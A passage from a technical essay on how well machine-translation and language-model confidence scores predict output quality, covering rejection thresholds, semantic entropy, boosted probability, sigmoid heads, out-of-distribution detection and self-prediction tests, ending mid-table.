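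The choice of loss also matters for generated text. Kumar and colleagues found that the PRR of their parsers' uncertainty scores changed with the measure of quality. Some parsers looked more reliable under a measure that gives partial credit for related concepts than under a stricter one.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks, each with its own definition of a bad answer. In one task, any statement that the supplied document didn't support counted as an error, even if it was true. In another, the question was about something that doesn't exist, and the model was supposed to decline to answer. The link between uncertainty and error was often weak, and the ranking of the scores changed substantially from task to task. The three models were small and from 2023, so the figures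 may not carry over to current systems. But there is no reason to expect one score to predict "unsupported by this document" and "false" equally well in a newer model.

### Disagreement among samples

BLEUVar and similar scores measure how much a system's sampled translations differ. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, worked out when such disagreement amounts to an expected loss. They treat the system's probabilities as beliefs about what a correct answer would be. If $\ell(y', y)$ is the loss from giving answer *y′* when the correct one is *y*, the best answer is the one with the lowest average loss under those beliefs, and the loss that remains is the uncertainty:

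$$R(x) = \min_{y'} E_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\bigl[\ell(y', y)\bigr]$$

When the answers are numbers and the loss is squared error, the best answer is the mean and $R(x)$ is the variance. Other losses give a different $R(x)$.

The chance of error also depends on which answer the service publishes. The German word *Bank* can mean a bank or a bench. Suppose a system translates it as "bank" in 80% of its samples for some sentence and as "bench" in the other 20%. If the service publishes the majority translation, it should expect to be wrong 20% of the time, according to the system's own probabilities. If it publishes a random sample, it should expect to be wrong 32% of the time, because it might publish "bank" when "bench" is right (0.8 × 0.2) or the reverse (0.2 × 0.8).

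Apart from its scale, BLEUVar is the average squared difference in wording between two samples. Readers don't always lose something when a translation is worded differently from the "correct" one, as the vegan sentence shows. If they did, BLEUVar would be the expected loss of publishing a random sample. The system also publishes the sample closest to the others rather than a random one, so its expected loss should be lower.

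All of this assumes that the system's beliefs are accurate. If "bench" is right in 60% of such sentences, the service that always publishes "bank" will be wrong 60% of the time, however many of its samples use that word. It is worse if a system turns a dose of 5 mg into 50 mg in every sample, because the disagreement is zero but the error could kill someone. Wang and Holmes accept that their measure may do worse than cruder ones when a model is badly calibrated.

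Disagreement can still be a good basis for rejection if it rises with loss across the sentences a service receives. Checking whether it does requires outputs whose loss has been measured.

### Ranking, level and correlation

A publisher with enough editors to check a fifth of its sentences needs to know which fifth to send them. The score can be on any scale, with values such as a confidence of −0.33 or a BLEUVar of 3,122, as long as a threshold separates the worst fifth from the rest. The order of sentences within the kept and rejected groups doesn't matter.

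A threshold set by cost requires more of a score, because the publisher who breaks even at 8% has to know whether a sentence's chance of being bad is above or below 8%. If the score gives 6% to sentences that are bad 15% of the time, the publisher will print them unchecked, losing an average of €7.50 on each to save a €4 check. The score has to be accurate only near the threshold. Giving 1% to sentences that are bad 4% of the time does no harm, because both figures lead to the same decision.

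*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each class of data. In translation, the equivalent is a separate threshold for each language, which would also help when an estimator gives good Estonian translations scores that are too low.

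Wang and Holmes extend calibration from right-or-wrong answers to losses of any size. Outputs with a predicted loss of 10, for example, should have an average actual loss of 10. Dawid's theorem doesn't guarantee this for a translation system that gets no feedback on its translations. If the predicted losses are generally too high or too low, a team can correct them afterwards with some rated translations, but this won't fix the order if the score ranks a bad translation above a good one.

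Franc and colleagues give two ways to learn a score from examples with known losses. The first is to predict the loss by minimising the squared error. With unlimited data this recovers $r(x)$ itself, so it gets both the order and the level right. The trained estimators in translation do much the same, with ratings in place of losses. The second method learns only the order. It multiplies each output's loss by the share of outputs that the score ranks as equally or more doubtful, and adds up the results. If an output has a large loss but a confident score, its loss is multiplied by a large share, so training pushes the output down the ranking. The total is always between half the area under the loss curve and the full area.

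Rejecting a fixed share of outputs, or those below a threshold set by cost, does not require a high correlation between score and rating over the whole range. Suppose people rate ten translations 95, 94, 93, 92, 91, 90, 89, 88, 20 and 10, and a score ranks the two bad ones correctly but reverses the order of the other eight. Its rank correlation with the ratings is about −0.02, but rejecting the two lowest-scored translations leaves an average rating of 91.5, the highest possible after rejecting two.

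Even the type of correlation can change the conclusion. If the score's values are the same ten numbers, but with the top eight assigned in reverse order, Pearson's *r* is 0.99. The reversal barely lowers *r* because the gap between the good and bad translations is so large.

A score can also correlate highly with human ratings and still fail to identify a dangerous output. Suppose nine translations have ratings from 95 down to 87, and a tenth, rated 5, gives a patient's dose as ten times the right amount. The score ranks the best seven correctly, the dangerous one eighth, and the ones rated 88 and 87 last. The rank correlation is 0.96. A service that rejects the two translations with the lowest scores will withhold two good ones and send out the dangerous one, and the average rating will fall from 82.4 to 81.1, whereas rejecting two at random would, on average, leave it unchanged.

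| | Score that reverses the good translations | Score that misses the dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with ratings | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| PRR over the whole curve | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Average rating before rejection | 76.2 | 82.4 |
| Average rating after rejecting two | 91.5 | 81.1 |
| Best possible average after rejecting two | 91.5 | 91.5 |

The PRR can't distinguish the two scores either, because it averages over every possible cut-off. The service uses only one cut-off, at which the first score is perfect and the second is worse than using no score.

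In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction for image classifiers. They recommend reporting results at a single cut-off to readers with a particular use in mind, and an average over all cut-offs to method developers. They also object that the usual average, on which PRR is based, gives too much weight to confident mistakes. In the weights above, a mistake in first place counts 29 times as much as one in tenth place. Their alternative divides the total loss of the kept outputs by the number of inputs received, rather than the number kept, which reduces the ratio to 10. When they ranked 13 confidence scores by each average, the rankings differed substantially on five of six datasets.

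Correlation is still a reasonable first check for someone who doesn't know where future users will set their cut-offs. D-TP's scores for Romanian correlated at 0.69 with ratings that ranged from terrible to excellent, and a user who rejects translations by a score like that will almost certainly reject many of the bad ones. But a service that knows its cut-off should test the score at that cut-off.

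### Finding very bad translations at WMT25

At WMT25, UvA-MT, the entry that used calibrated likelihood, did badly on the main tests but well on a task closer to rejection. It came 40th of 45 automatic scorers on the average of the segment-level and system-level tests, and last at the system level. But when Lavie and colleagues tested how well each scorer identified translations that an annotator had rated below 10, UvA-MT came sixth, ahead of every version of MetricX-25.

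Other scorers' ranks also depended on the task. Claude 4 was best at finding very bad translations but only 37th at the segment level. The character-matching measure chrF was second at the segment level and 31st at finding very bad translations.

The languages differ a great deal, however. The table gives F1 scores for translations from English.

| Target language | UvA-MT | Source-only baseline | Second human annotator |
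|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 76% | 76% | 98% |
| Bhojpuri | 49% | 18% | 78% |
| Serbian | 69% | 8% | 86% |
| Estonian | 16% | 14% | 24% |
| Icelandic | 36% | 26% | 46% |
| Russian | 10% | 13% | 13% |

Serbian and Bhojpuri account for about nine tenths of UvA-MT's total lead over the baseline, and in Egyptian Arabic it has no lead. If a share *p* of the translations is very bad, flagging every translation gives an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*), so an F1 of 76% requires no skill when *p* is about 61%. Many scorers got exactly 76% in Arabic, which suggests that most of the Arabic translations were very bad and that these scorers could do no better than flag nearly everything. In Russian, even the second annotator reached an F1 of only 13%, so there was little agreement between annotators for a scorer to predict.

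The Serbian result is also hard to explain. Likelihood might easily detect Serbian in the wrong script, but chrF should detect it too, since a Latin text shares hardly any characters with a Cyrillic reference, and chrF's F1 was only 17%. Either annotators gave many of the Latin translations 10 points or more, or many of the very bad translations had some other fault. The organisers don't break the result down by type of error.

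All these F1 scores also benefit from thresholds chosen in hindsight, so a service should expect worse results. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tests programs written by language models and avoids this problem by choosing the rejection threshold on one part of the data and measuring the results on another.

F1 doesn't reflect a service's costs either, because it counts a missed disaster and a needless check equally. It equals twice the number of bad translations caught, divided by the number flagged plus the number that are bad. Flagging one more translation, which has a chance *q* of being bad, adds 2*q* to the top on average and 1 to the bottom. This raises F1 only if *q* is more than half the current F1. At UvA-MT's F1 of 69% for Serbian, that means flagging only translations with at least a 35% chance of being very bad. The publisher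 who breaks even at 8% would want to flag many more.

The contrast with the main tests also has more than one cause. UvA-MT did worst on the system-level test, which gives little information about individual outputs. At the segment level it came 29th, which is mediocre rather than terrible. Some of the change in rank must come from the segment-level test comparing only translations of the same text, and not from the special importance of the lowest ratings.

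The results are good evidence that a scorer's rank on one test poorly predicts its rank on another. They are much weaker evidence that a service should use likelihood to decide what to reject, because most of the translations came from other systems and the gains were large in only two of the six languages.

### Unfamiliar input or failure of any cause

Xiao and colleagues mainly demonstrated that a score rose when a system for translating German received Dutch. The expected-loss rule doesn't count unfamiliar input as a loss. If the system happens to translate a Dutch sentence well, rejecting it wastes a human translator's time, and mistranslating an ordinary German sentence harms the reader as much as mistranslating a Dutch one. The difference between unfamiliar input and bad translation hardly mattered for Dutch, because nearly all the translations were bad. With milder changes, such as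 a new subject or dialect, many translations may be fine.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) raised this objection to research on image classifiers in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Researchers in several fields claimed to be making classifiers safer by detecting their mistakes. But those working on out-of-distribution detection tested their methods on whether they could identify images unlike the training data, whether or not the classifier labelled those images correctly. A classifier that tells apes from bears may correctly label a breed of ape it has never encountered and mislabel an ordinary bear. The usual test rewards a method for rejecting the correct label on the ape and accepting the wrong one on the bear.

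People also disagree about which inputs count as unlike the training data. A house number is clearly out of place in a test of apes and bears, but a blurred photograph of a bear could count either way. Whether the classifier got the label right is much clearer.

Jaeger and colleagues then compared how well methods from all these fields detect mistakes. The table shows some of the results for one classifier, trained on images of 100 types of object. The figures are error rates among the images kept, averaged over all cut-offs. The two scores are the probability of the chosen label and the distance between the network's internal representation of an image and those of the training images.

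| Test images | Probability of the chosen label | Distance from training images |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Artificially corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New subtypes of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Objects from another collection | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The distance did better on objects from another collection, where every label is wrong and so every unfamiliar object is also a mislabelled one. It did much worse on new subtypes, which the classifier often labelled correctly. Across the study, no method from the literature consistently beat scores based on the probability of the chosen label. The study tested image classifiers with a fixed list of labels, and a translation has no single label whose probability could be used in the same way.

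Even a score this simple can lose information to rounding. The best classifiers produced many probabilities so close to 1 that computers rounded them to exactly 1, which left wrong answers tied with right ones. For one of these classifiers, the chance that a wrong answer got a lower score than a right one was 69% with 16-bit numbers, 86% with 32-bit numbers and 95% with 64-bit numbers.

Jaeger and colleagues also point out that some methods change the answers as well as the scores. One trained confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones better than a dropout score did, but averaging over dropout runs also made the classifier more accurate, and overall the dropout method let fewer mistakes through. BLEUVar also changes the published translation. A service should count the bad translations that reach readers, whether a method reduces them by preventing errors or by catching them.

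Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the reverse objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, arguing that people who want to find unfamiliar inputs shouldn't use a classifier's uncertainty to do it. An ambiguous photograph of a familiar animal produces high uncertainty, while a classifier of cats and dogs may label a truck a dog with low uncertainty. Bigger models, more data and better estimates of epistemic uncertainty don't remove the problem, because uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different things.

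Hofman and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that each purpose needs its own measure. In their tests, mutual information, which measures how much the predictions of several plausible versions of a network differ from their average, worked best for finding unfamiliar images. With dropout and a network trained on ten types of object, it was higher for an image from a set of 100 other types than for a familiar image 83% of the time. For a measure of disagreement about only the most likely label, the figure was 70%. That second measure did better than mutual information at choosing which examples to have people label. For rejection, their proof supports using total uncertainty, which includes both the uncertainty that more data could remove and the uncertainty that would remain.

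A score does well on a retention curve if it predicts loss from any source, so a measure of epistemic uncertainty alone would be at a disadvantage. BLEUVar may have done well on the curves in the 2020 experiments partly because it doesn't measure only epistemic uncertainty.

Unfamiliar input still deserves attention. A service may have found, on the kinds of text it had already handled, that 5% of translations with a certain score are bad. On a new kind of text, the rate for the same score might be 30%, and the 5% is a guess until someone has checked a sample. A cautious publisher could assume a higher expected loss for such text and send more of it to a translator. This fits Chow's rule, because the publisher uses unfamiliarity to adjust the estimate of loss instead of replacing it.

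An unfamiliar input can also matter for reasons unrelated to the quality of its translation. A hospital may approve a system for discharge instructions but forbid its use for consent forms. Even a perfect translation of a consent form would then break the rules, so the hospital needs a way to recognise consent forms, which a score for translation quality doesn't provide.

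## Why confidence and quality come apart

A hospital that has decided which errors matter still needs a score that tracks those errors, and a system's own confidence can fail to do so for several unrelated reasons. A better formula or better training can fix some of these problems. Others come from what confidence measures, or from the translations used to test it, and changing the score will not remove them.

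### Several right answers

The German sentence about vegan dishes can begin with "Basically" or "Essentially" in English. The dishes can be "for", "there for" or "available for" people, and the people can be "everyone" or "all". That makes 12 acceptable translations. A system that knew German perfectly and had no preference among them would give each one a probability of 1/12, or about 8%. With *N* equally good outputs,

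$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}, \qquad -\log p(y \mid x) = \log N$$

so the system looks more doubtful the more good outputs there are, even if it never makes a mistake. A system that gave 8% to the only correct translation of some other sentence would be in real trouble, but its score would be the same.

Comparing samples has the same weakness. The five samples that Xiao and colleagues printed mostly paraphrase one another, yet they scored 3,122, which is above the average for German sentences with translations this short. BLEU counts shared sequences of up to four words. A seven-word sentence contains only four four-word sequences, and replacing "there" with "available" changes three of them.

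Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, looked for this effect in Whisper, an OpenAI model that transcribes and translates speech. A recording has one correct transcript, and when Whisper transcribed, the word it chose usually had a probability close to 1. When it translated speech from the same test set, the probabilities were much more spread out, and several words were often nearly tied for the highest. Translation is also harder than transcription, so some of the spread must have been real uncertainty.

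### Boosted probability

Dinh and Niehues' remedy, which they later called boosted probability, adds the probabilities of a word's close alternatives to its own. At each step, the method sorts the vocabulary from most to least probable and finds the last big drop. For text translation, a drop is big if it exceeds both 0.1 and 30% of the higher probability. The words above the drop are "dominant". If the system chose a dominant word, that word's score is the total probability of all the dominant words. Any other word keeps its own probability. The sentence's score is the average of its words' scores.

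Suppose "Basically" has a probability of 0.5, "Essentially" has 0.4, and no other word has more than 0.03. The last big drop comes after "Essentially", so either word would score their combined probability, 0.9. Similarly, if "there" has 0.4, "for" 0.35 and "available" 0.2, each would score 0.95. If the other words keep their probabilities from the invented example near the start, the average for the vegan sentence rises from 0.75 to 0.89.

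Across 14 combinations of model, task and test set, boosted probability had an average correlation of 0.293 with output quality, compared with 0.085 for the plain probability of the whole output. This gap overstates the benefit of boosting, because only the boosted score of the two is averaged over words. The mean entropy of the system's word choices, which is also averaged over words, reached 0.222, so boosting itself probably added about 0.07 rather than 0.21. These tests also measured quality with automatic metrics rather than human ratings.

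The method assumes that when several words share the top probabilities, they are all good, which isn't always true. Whisper Tiny, the smallest version of Whisper, translated a Chinese sentence about trains and cars as "There we have it." After "There we", the model split the probability among "are", "have" and "go", which are all common in English but unrelated to the Chinese sentence. Boosting raises the score of this bad translation. Among five sizes of Whisper, the method worked better for the ones that translated better.

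### The sigmoid head

A year later, Dinh and Niehues (2026), in *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity*, changed the network instead of the formula. A translation network computes a number $z_i$ for each word *i* in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities have to add up to 1, so "begin" and "start" can't both get 0.9 as translations of *anfangen*. They could with the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z_i})$, because it scores each word separately.

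Swapping the functions isn't enough, because training also treats every word except the one in the reference as wrong. Suppose half the training examples have "I will begin" and the other half "I will start". If *p* is the sigmoid score for "begin", its average loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at *p* = ½. The system still looks unsure about a perfectly good word.

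Dinh and Niehues therefore added a second output layer, the sigmoid head, to a finished model and trained it with a different set of wrong words. Each reference word counts as right, and ten other words, drawn mostly according to how common they are, count as wrong. Words that are dominant in the original model's output probabilities are never drawn. "Start" therefore never counts as wrong when the reference has "begin", and its score can rise above ½. This training uses the same kind of text as ordinary training and no human ratings.

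For DeltaLM, a translation model, the sigmoid head's scores on one English–German test had a correlation of 0.209 with an automatic quality measure when likely alternatives could be drawn, and 0.508 when they were excluded. This is good evidence that competition among correct answers causes much of the model's unduly low confidence.

The team used human ratings only for translations by other systems. A model called Tower scored these translations by computing the probability of each word. The table gives average correlations with the human ratings.

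| Test text | Ordinary probability | Boosted probability | Sigmoid head | CometKiwi (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT24, four language pairs | 0.058 | 0.170 | 0.217 | 0.377 |
| Biomedical, seven language pairs | 0.098 | 0.314 | 0.325 | 0.197 |

Both remedies do much better than ordinary probability, but that is a weak baseline. None of these figures measures how well a system's confidence in its own translations predicts human ratings of them.

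The ordinary probability correctly measures the chance of one exact wording. This is a fault only when the score is supposed to measure quality, and the fault can then be partly fixed.

### Grouping samples by meaning

Semantic entropy deals with paraphrases by sorting samples into groups before measuring how much they differ. As Agnimo and colleagues describe it, a second model checks whether each answer implies the other, and two answers go into the same group if the implication holds both ways. The probability of a group $C_m$ is the total probability of its samples, rescaled so that all the groups add up to 1. The score is the entropy of the groups:

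$$U(x) = -\sum_{m} P(C_m \mid x)\log P(C_m \mid x)$$

If all five vegan translations are in one group, the entropy is 0. The second model might classify "available for everyone" as slightly different in meaning from "for everyone" and put that sample in its own group. With equally probable samples, the entropy would then be 0.50, and five separate groups would give 1.61.

Grouping samples by meaning also discards some differences that raters care about. One of the five samples contains the German word "vegane". It has the same meaning as the others, but a rater would probably mark the leftover German as an error.

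Grouping answers by meaning doesn't help with the many questions that have several right answers with different meanings. A model asked to name a desert animal might say "camel" one time and "scorpion" the next, and these correct answers would go in different groups. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured the effect with 539 sets of matched questions. In each set, one version had a single right answer, another accepted any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," and a third left out a detail needed to answer. GPT-5 marked the answers from five language models and agreed with a human marker at least 98% of the time in a check of 450 answers.

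The average PRR of semantic entropy was 0.589 for questions with one right answer and 0.429 for questions with several. All 16 scores in the study got worse on average, but not for every model. With the small Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy improved slightly, from 0.611 to 0.640, while with the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, it fell from 0.743 to 0.237. The paper suggests that a small model may have learned only one of the right answers and keep repeating it, while a large one has learned several and alternates between them. The study didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, learning more can make a model's confidence a worse guide to its mistakes.

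### Mistakes that every sample repeats

The German word *eventuell* means "possibly", but it looks like "eventually". A system that learned the wrong meaning from badly translated web pages will translate a sentence saying that a doctor might come tomorrow as one saying that the doctor will eventually come. As with Serbian in the wrong script, every sample may repeat the mistake, and semantic entropy will then be 0. A sigmoid head trained on those pages would also give the mistranslation a high score.

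Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, had models translate English sentences about people at work into languages that mark gender, drawing 128 samples for each sentence. They measured disagreement with an entropy based on how similar the samples are, which is 0 when they are all alike. In one sentence, a mechanic calls to report that "she had completed the repair". The Russian model never produced a feminine form, and the entropy was 0.00. When the mechanic was "he", and the masculine was right, the entropy was 0.33. Using agreement to judge reliability would therefore have favored the wrong translation.

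The Spanish model had a weaker form of the same bias. It used the feminine in 43 of the 128 samples for "she", and the entropy was 1.64, compared with 0.75 for "he". Disagreement among samples can expose a mistake that a system has partly learned, but not one it has learned completely.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), by Farquhar, Gal and colleagues, uses semantic entropy to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the model may answer differently if asked again. It excludes cases where a model is consistently wrong because of errors in its training data.

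The confidence accurately reflects what the system learned, because the system did learn that *eventuell* means "eventually". This is a fault only if the confidence is meant to help decide which outputs to reject. It fails at that, and fixing the problem requires better training data or a check that doesn't have the same error.

### Unfamiliar input

The German word *Masche* usually means a trick or scam in news, but a stitch in knitting patterns. A system trained on news might translate "cast on 40 stitches" as something about 40 scams, and give "scams" a high probability because the other meaning never appeared in its training data. This high confidence is a fault because the system has no basis for it, but low confidence in a lucky guess, like that of the translator who knew no Dutch, is not a fault.

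Since probability can be high on unfamiliar text, some researchers measure the unfamiliarity directly. Ren, Luo and colleagues did so for summaries and translations in *Out-of-distribution detection and selective generation for conditional language models* (2023). Selective generation means keeping only the outputs that are likely to be good, which is rejection under another name. Their method measures how far a text is from the training texts, much like the distance score for images. A common formula for this is the Mahalanobis distance,

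$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

where *h* is the list of numbers representing the new text, $\mu$ is the average over the training texts, and $\Sigma$ describes how those texts vary. With a single number, an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a text at 16 would be 3 units away.

In the hallucination study by Agnimo and colleagues, distance was among the five worst of the 46 scores in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. On answers meant to stick to a supplied document, its PRR was −0.48, far worse than rejecting at random. Combining distance with likelihood gave almost the same results as likelihood alone. The researchers suggest that a made-up statement may look typical because it comes from the same model as the true ones.

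But the team fitted the distance separately for each task, using questions from the same collection as the test questions, so the test included little unfamiliar input. The result shows that distance is a poor guide to mistakes on familiar material, much as Jaeger's group found for new subtypes of animals and objects. A service that sometimes receives knitting patterns could still use distance to detect them.

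Trained estimators also have trouble with unfamiliar text. Xiao and colleagues claimed this in 2020 without testing it, and the sigmoid-head experiments provide some evidence for it. German, Spanish, Chinese and Russian are the four target languages that appear in both tests in the table above. For these languages, CometKiwi's average correlation with human ratings fell from 0.377 on the WMT24 texts to 0.206 on the biomedical ones, while the sigmoid head's rose from 0.217 to 0.343. CometKiwi was trained on ratings of WMT translations, so biomedical text was less familiar to it. The two tests used different texts and ratings, so the size of each change means little, but the reversal in ranking is hard to dismiss. The CometKiwi model tested was from 2022, and newer estimators may cope better.

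### Ambiguous questions and false premises

Some inputs don't contain enough information for anyone to answer well. One question in *Why Don't You Know?* asks which Indo-Aryan language, "mainly spoken in that region", has official recognition in India, without saying which region. The sensible response is to ask, but three of the five models never asked for clarification, and the other two did so less than 4% of the time. They picked an interpretation and answered, often assigning the answer a high probability and giving much the same one in every sample. The uncertainty scores for these answers tended to be lower than for ordinary wrong answers.

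The table shows the average PRR of four scores. An answer to an ambiguous question counts as wrong unless the model asks for clarification.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, with ambiguous questions added | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
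| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Probability the model states when asked | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Questions with several right answers lower the PRR because good outputs get confidence scores that are too low, while ambiguous questions lower it because outputs score too high when the model should have asked for clarification. A single correction, such as raising every score, can't fix both problems.

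Some of the fall may come from the test itself, because adding 539 ambiguous questions that models almost always get "wrong" changes the mix of right and wrong answers, which affects PRR. With these questions added, the PRR of GPT-4.1's answer probability fell from 0.495 to 0.424, but the chance that a wrong answer looked more doubtful than a right one barely changed, from 72.2% to 72.9%. GPT-4.1's stated probabilities did much worse on the mixed set, with a PRR of 0.305 compared with 0.855 on clear questions alone, although the higher figure is based on only 28 wrong answers.

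Two newer models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, showed the same general pattern, but once ambiguous questions were added, asking them for a probability worked better than comparing their samples. Adding these questions lowered the PRR of GPT-5.4's stated probabilities from 0.625 to 0.577, and that of agreement among its samples from 0.690 to 0.397. For GPT-5.6, the PRR fell from 0.478 to 0.387 for stated probabilities and from 0.623 to 0.202 for sample agreement. These models may detect that a question is unclear even when they go on to answer it.

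Ambiguity in translation can have the same effect. When the English text referred to a mechanic as "they", all 128 French samples used the masculine, and the entropy was 0.00. Across the whole dataset, the Spanish and French models were less uncertain on average about ambiguous sentences than about clear ones. All the Ukrainian models and most of the Russian ones were more uncertain about the ambiguous sentences, as they should be, although the Spanish and French models translated better. High confidence needn't disagree with the ratings here, because the professional translators who annotated a sample of the data treated both genders as correct when the English didn't specify one. The problem is that a reader of the translation never learns that the English allowed either gender.

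A question can also have a false premise, as when Agnimo and colleagues asked about things that don't exist. The table shows PRR for that task and their other three, averaged over the three models and calculated over the whole rejection curve. *Why Don't You Know?* calculated PRR only up to 75% rejection, so its figures aren't directly comparable.

| Score | Faithful to a document | Short factual answers | Long factual texts | Things that don't exist |
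|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | −0.05 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Number of tokens in the answer | 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.41 |

Rejecting the longest answers worked better than either measure of uncertainty on two of the four tasks. Longer answers have more room for mistakes. For one model, the share of answers with an unsupported statement rose from 27% among the shortest fifth to 85% among the longest. The probability of a whole answer also falls with length, which probably explains much of its success. When the team averaged the probability per token, its PRR fell to −0.03 on the document task and −0.06 on the task about things that don't exist.

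Semantic entropy has its own problem with long answers. In the formula above, each sample counts in proportion to its probability. If two 200-token answers differ by 0.05 in average log-probability per token, the total difference is 10, and the more probable answer counts about 22,000 times as much as the other. The entropy is then close to 0 whatever the answers mean. Counting every sample equally avoids this, but two long answers seldom imply each other in every detail, so nearly every sample would form its own group.

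We would expect a model that nearly always answers to have low uncertainty about an unclear question. This becomes a fault when a service could have asked the user what they meant. The service would then need to know why an answer is doubtful as well as how doubtful it is. If the model lacks knowledge, the service should look the answer up or withhold it. If there are several right answers, it can give any of them. If the question is unclear, it has to ask the user to clarify.

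### When quality hardly varies

Confidence and ratings can also correlate poorly without anything being wrong with either. Suppose a score rises in a straight line with quality, plus some random error whose size is the same for good and bad translations. Over a wide range of quality, their correlation is *r*. Now test the same score on translations whose quality varies less, with a standard deviation only *u* times as large. The part of the score's variance that comes from quality shrinks by a factor of $u^2$, and the part that comes from error stays the same. The new correlation is

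$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

Statisticians call this range restriction. If *r* is 0.70 and the spread shrinks to 40% of its original size, the new correlation is 0.28/0.767, or about 0.37, even though the score is as accurate as before.

This may explain most of the gap between Romanian and German in the experiments by Fomicheva's group, where D-TP's correlation with ratings was 0.69 for Romanian and 0.26 for German. The middle half of the ratings spanned 42 points for Romanian and 12 for German. With *u* set to 12/42, the formula reduces Romanian's 0.69 to 0.26. The exact match is partly luck, since the systems and languages differed in other ways. For Estonian, the same calculation predicts 0.74, but the actual correlation was 0.64.

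Range restriction might also have affected the 2025 experiments by Dinh and Niehues, who compared the best and worst translation systems at WMT22. CometKiwi's scores correlated at 0.453 with human ratings of the worst system's translations and at 0.202 with those of the best. The range-restriction formula gives the lower correlation if the best system's quality varied about 41% as much as the worst's. The paper doesn't report the variation, and the correlation may instead have fallen because a good system's remaining errors are harder to spot. Either way, a falling correlation as systems improve doesn't show that their confidence has become less informative.

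A service whose translations are uniformly good gains less from rejecting the ones with the lowest confidence scores. If confidence scores and human ratings follow a normal distribution, rejecting the lowest-scored 20% raises the average rating by about 0.35 times the correlation times the standard deviation of the ratings. With a correlation of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 25 points, the gain is 6.1 points. If the correlation falls to 0.37 and the standard deviation to 10 points, the gain is 1.3 points, and even a perfect confidence score would raise it only to 3.5.

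## Whether a model knows more about its output than an outsider does

When quality varies enough to make rejecting some outputs worthwhile, a service still has to choose between the model's own confidence and an outsider's score. The model's confidence needs no human ratings, but that advantage shrinks as general-purpose language models get better at judging text they didn't write. Self-assessed confidence will keep a distinct role only if the model has information about its mistakes that an outsider can't get from the input and output.

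A model may hold information about its output that an outsider lacks. Suppose someone asks a language model when a minor poet was born, and it answers 1871. A second model trained on nothing about the poet can estimate that the question is obscure and that 1871 is plausible, but it can't determine whether the first model learned the year from a biography or made it up. If that difference leaves a trace inside the first model, a score computed from the trace could separate remembered years from invented ones. The view that confidence describes the state of the model depends on such traces existing. If they don't exist, or if they add nothing to what an outsider can work out, a service may as well use a separate estimator to decide which answers to reject.

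### Testing for privileged access

Philosophers call a person's special knowledge of their own mind "privileged access". *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to language models. It defines a model as learning a fact about itself by introspection if the model reports the fact correctly but a stronger model does not when given the first model's training data and the same question.

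Handing over all the training data is impractical, so the usual test trains both models on a record of one model's outputs. To test for knowledge of errors, models A and B both study a list of A's past answers marked right or wrong. Each then predicts whether A's answers to new questions are right. If A predicts better than B, A may have private information, or it may just be the better judge. Running the test in both directions separates these explanations. Write $s(P,T)$ for how well model *P* predicts the mistakes of model *T*. The average advantage of self-prediction is

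$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[s(A,A) - s(B,A) + s(B,B) - s(A,B)\bigr]$$

If A is a better judge of everybody, it gains in the first difference what it loses in the second, and $\Delta$ is 0.

### Qwen and Llama predict each other's mistakes

Hanqi Xiao (not the Tim Xiao of the 2020 dispute), Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran this test on two large open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. The models wrote paragraph-length answers to multiple-choice exam questions, and another model marked them against the answer key. Each predictor trained on about 10,000 marked answers, then gave a probability that each of about 3,500 new answers was right. In one version, the predictor received the question and the answer, while in the other it received only the question and predicted whether the target model would answer correctly.

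AUROC in the table is the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing.

| Predictor | Whose answers | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, answer shown | AUROC, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
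| Llama | Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |

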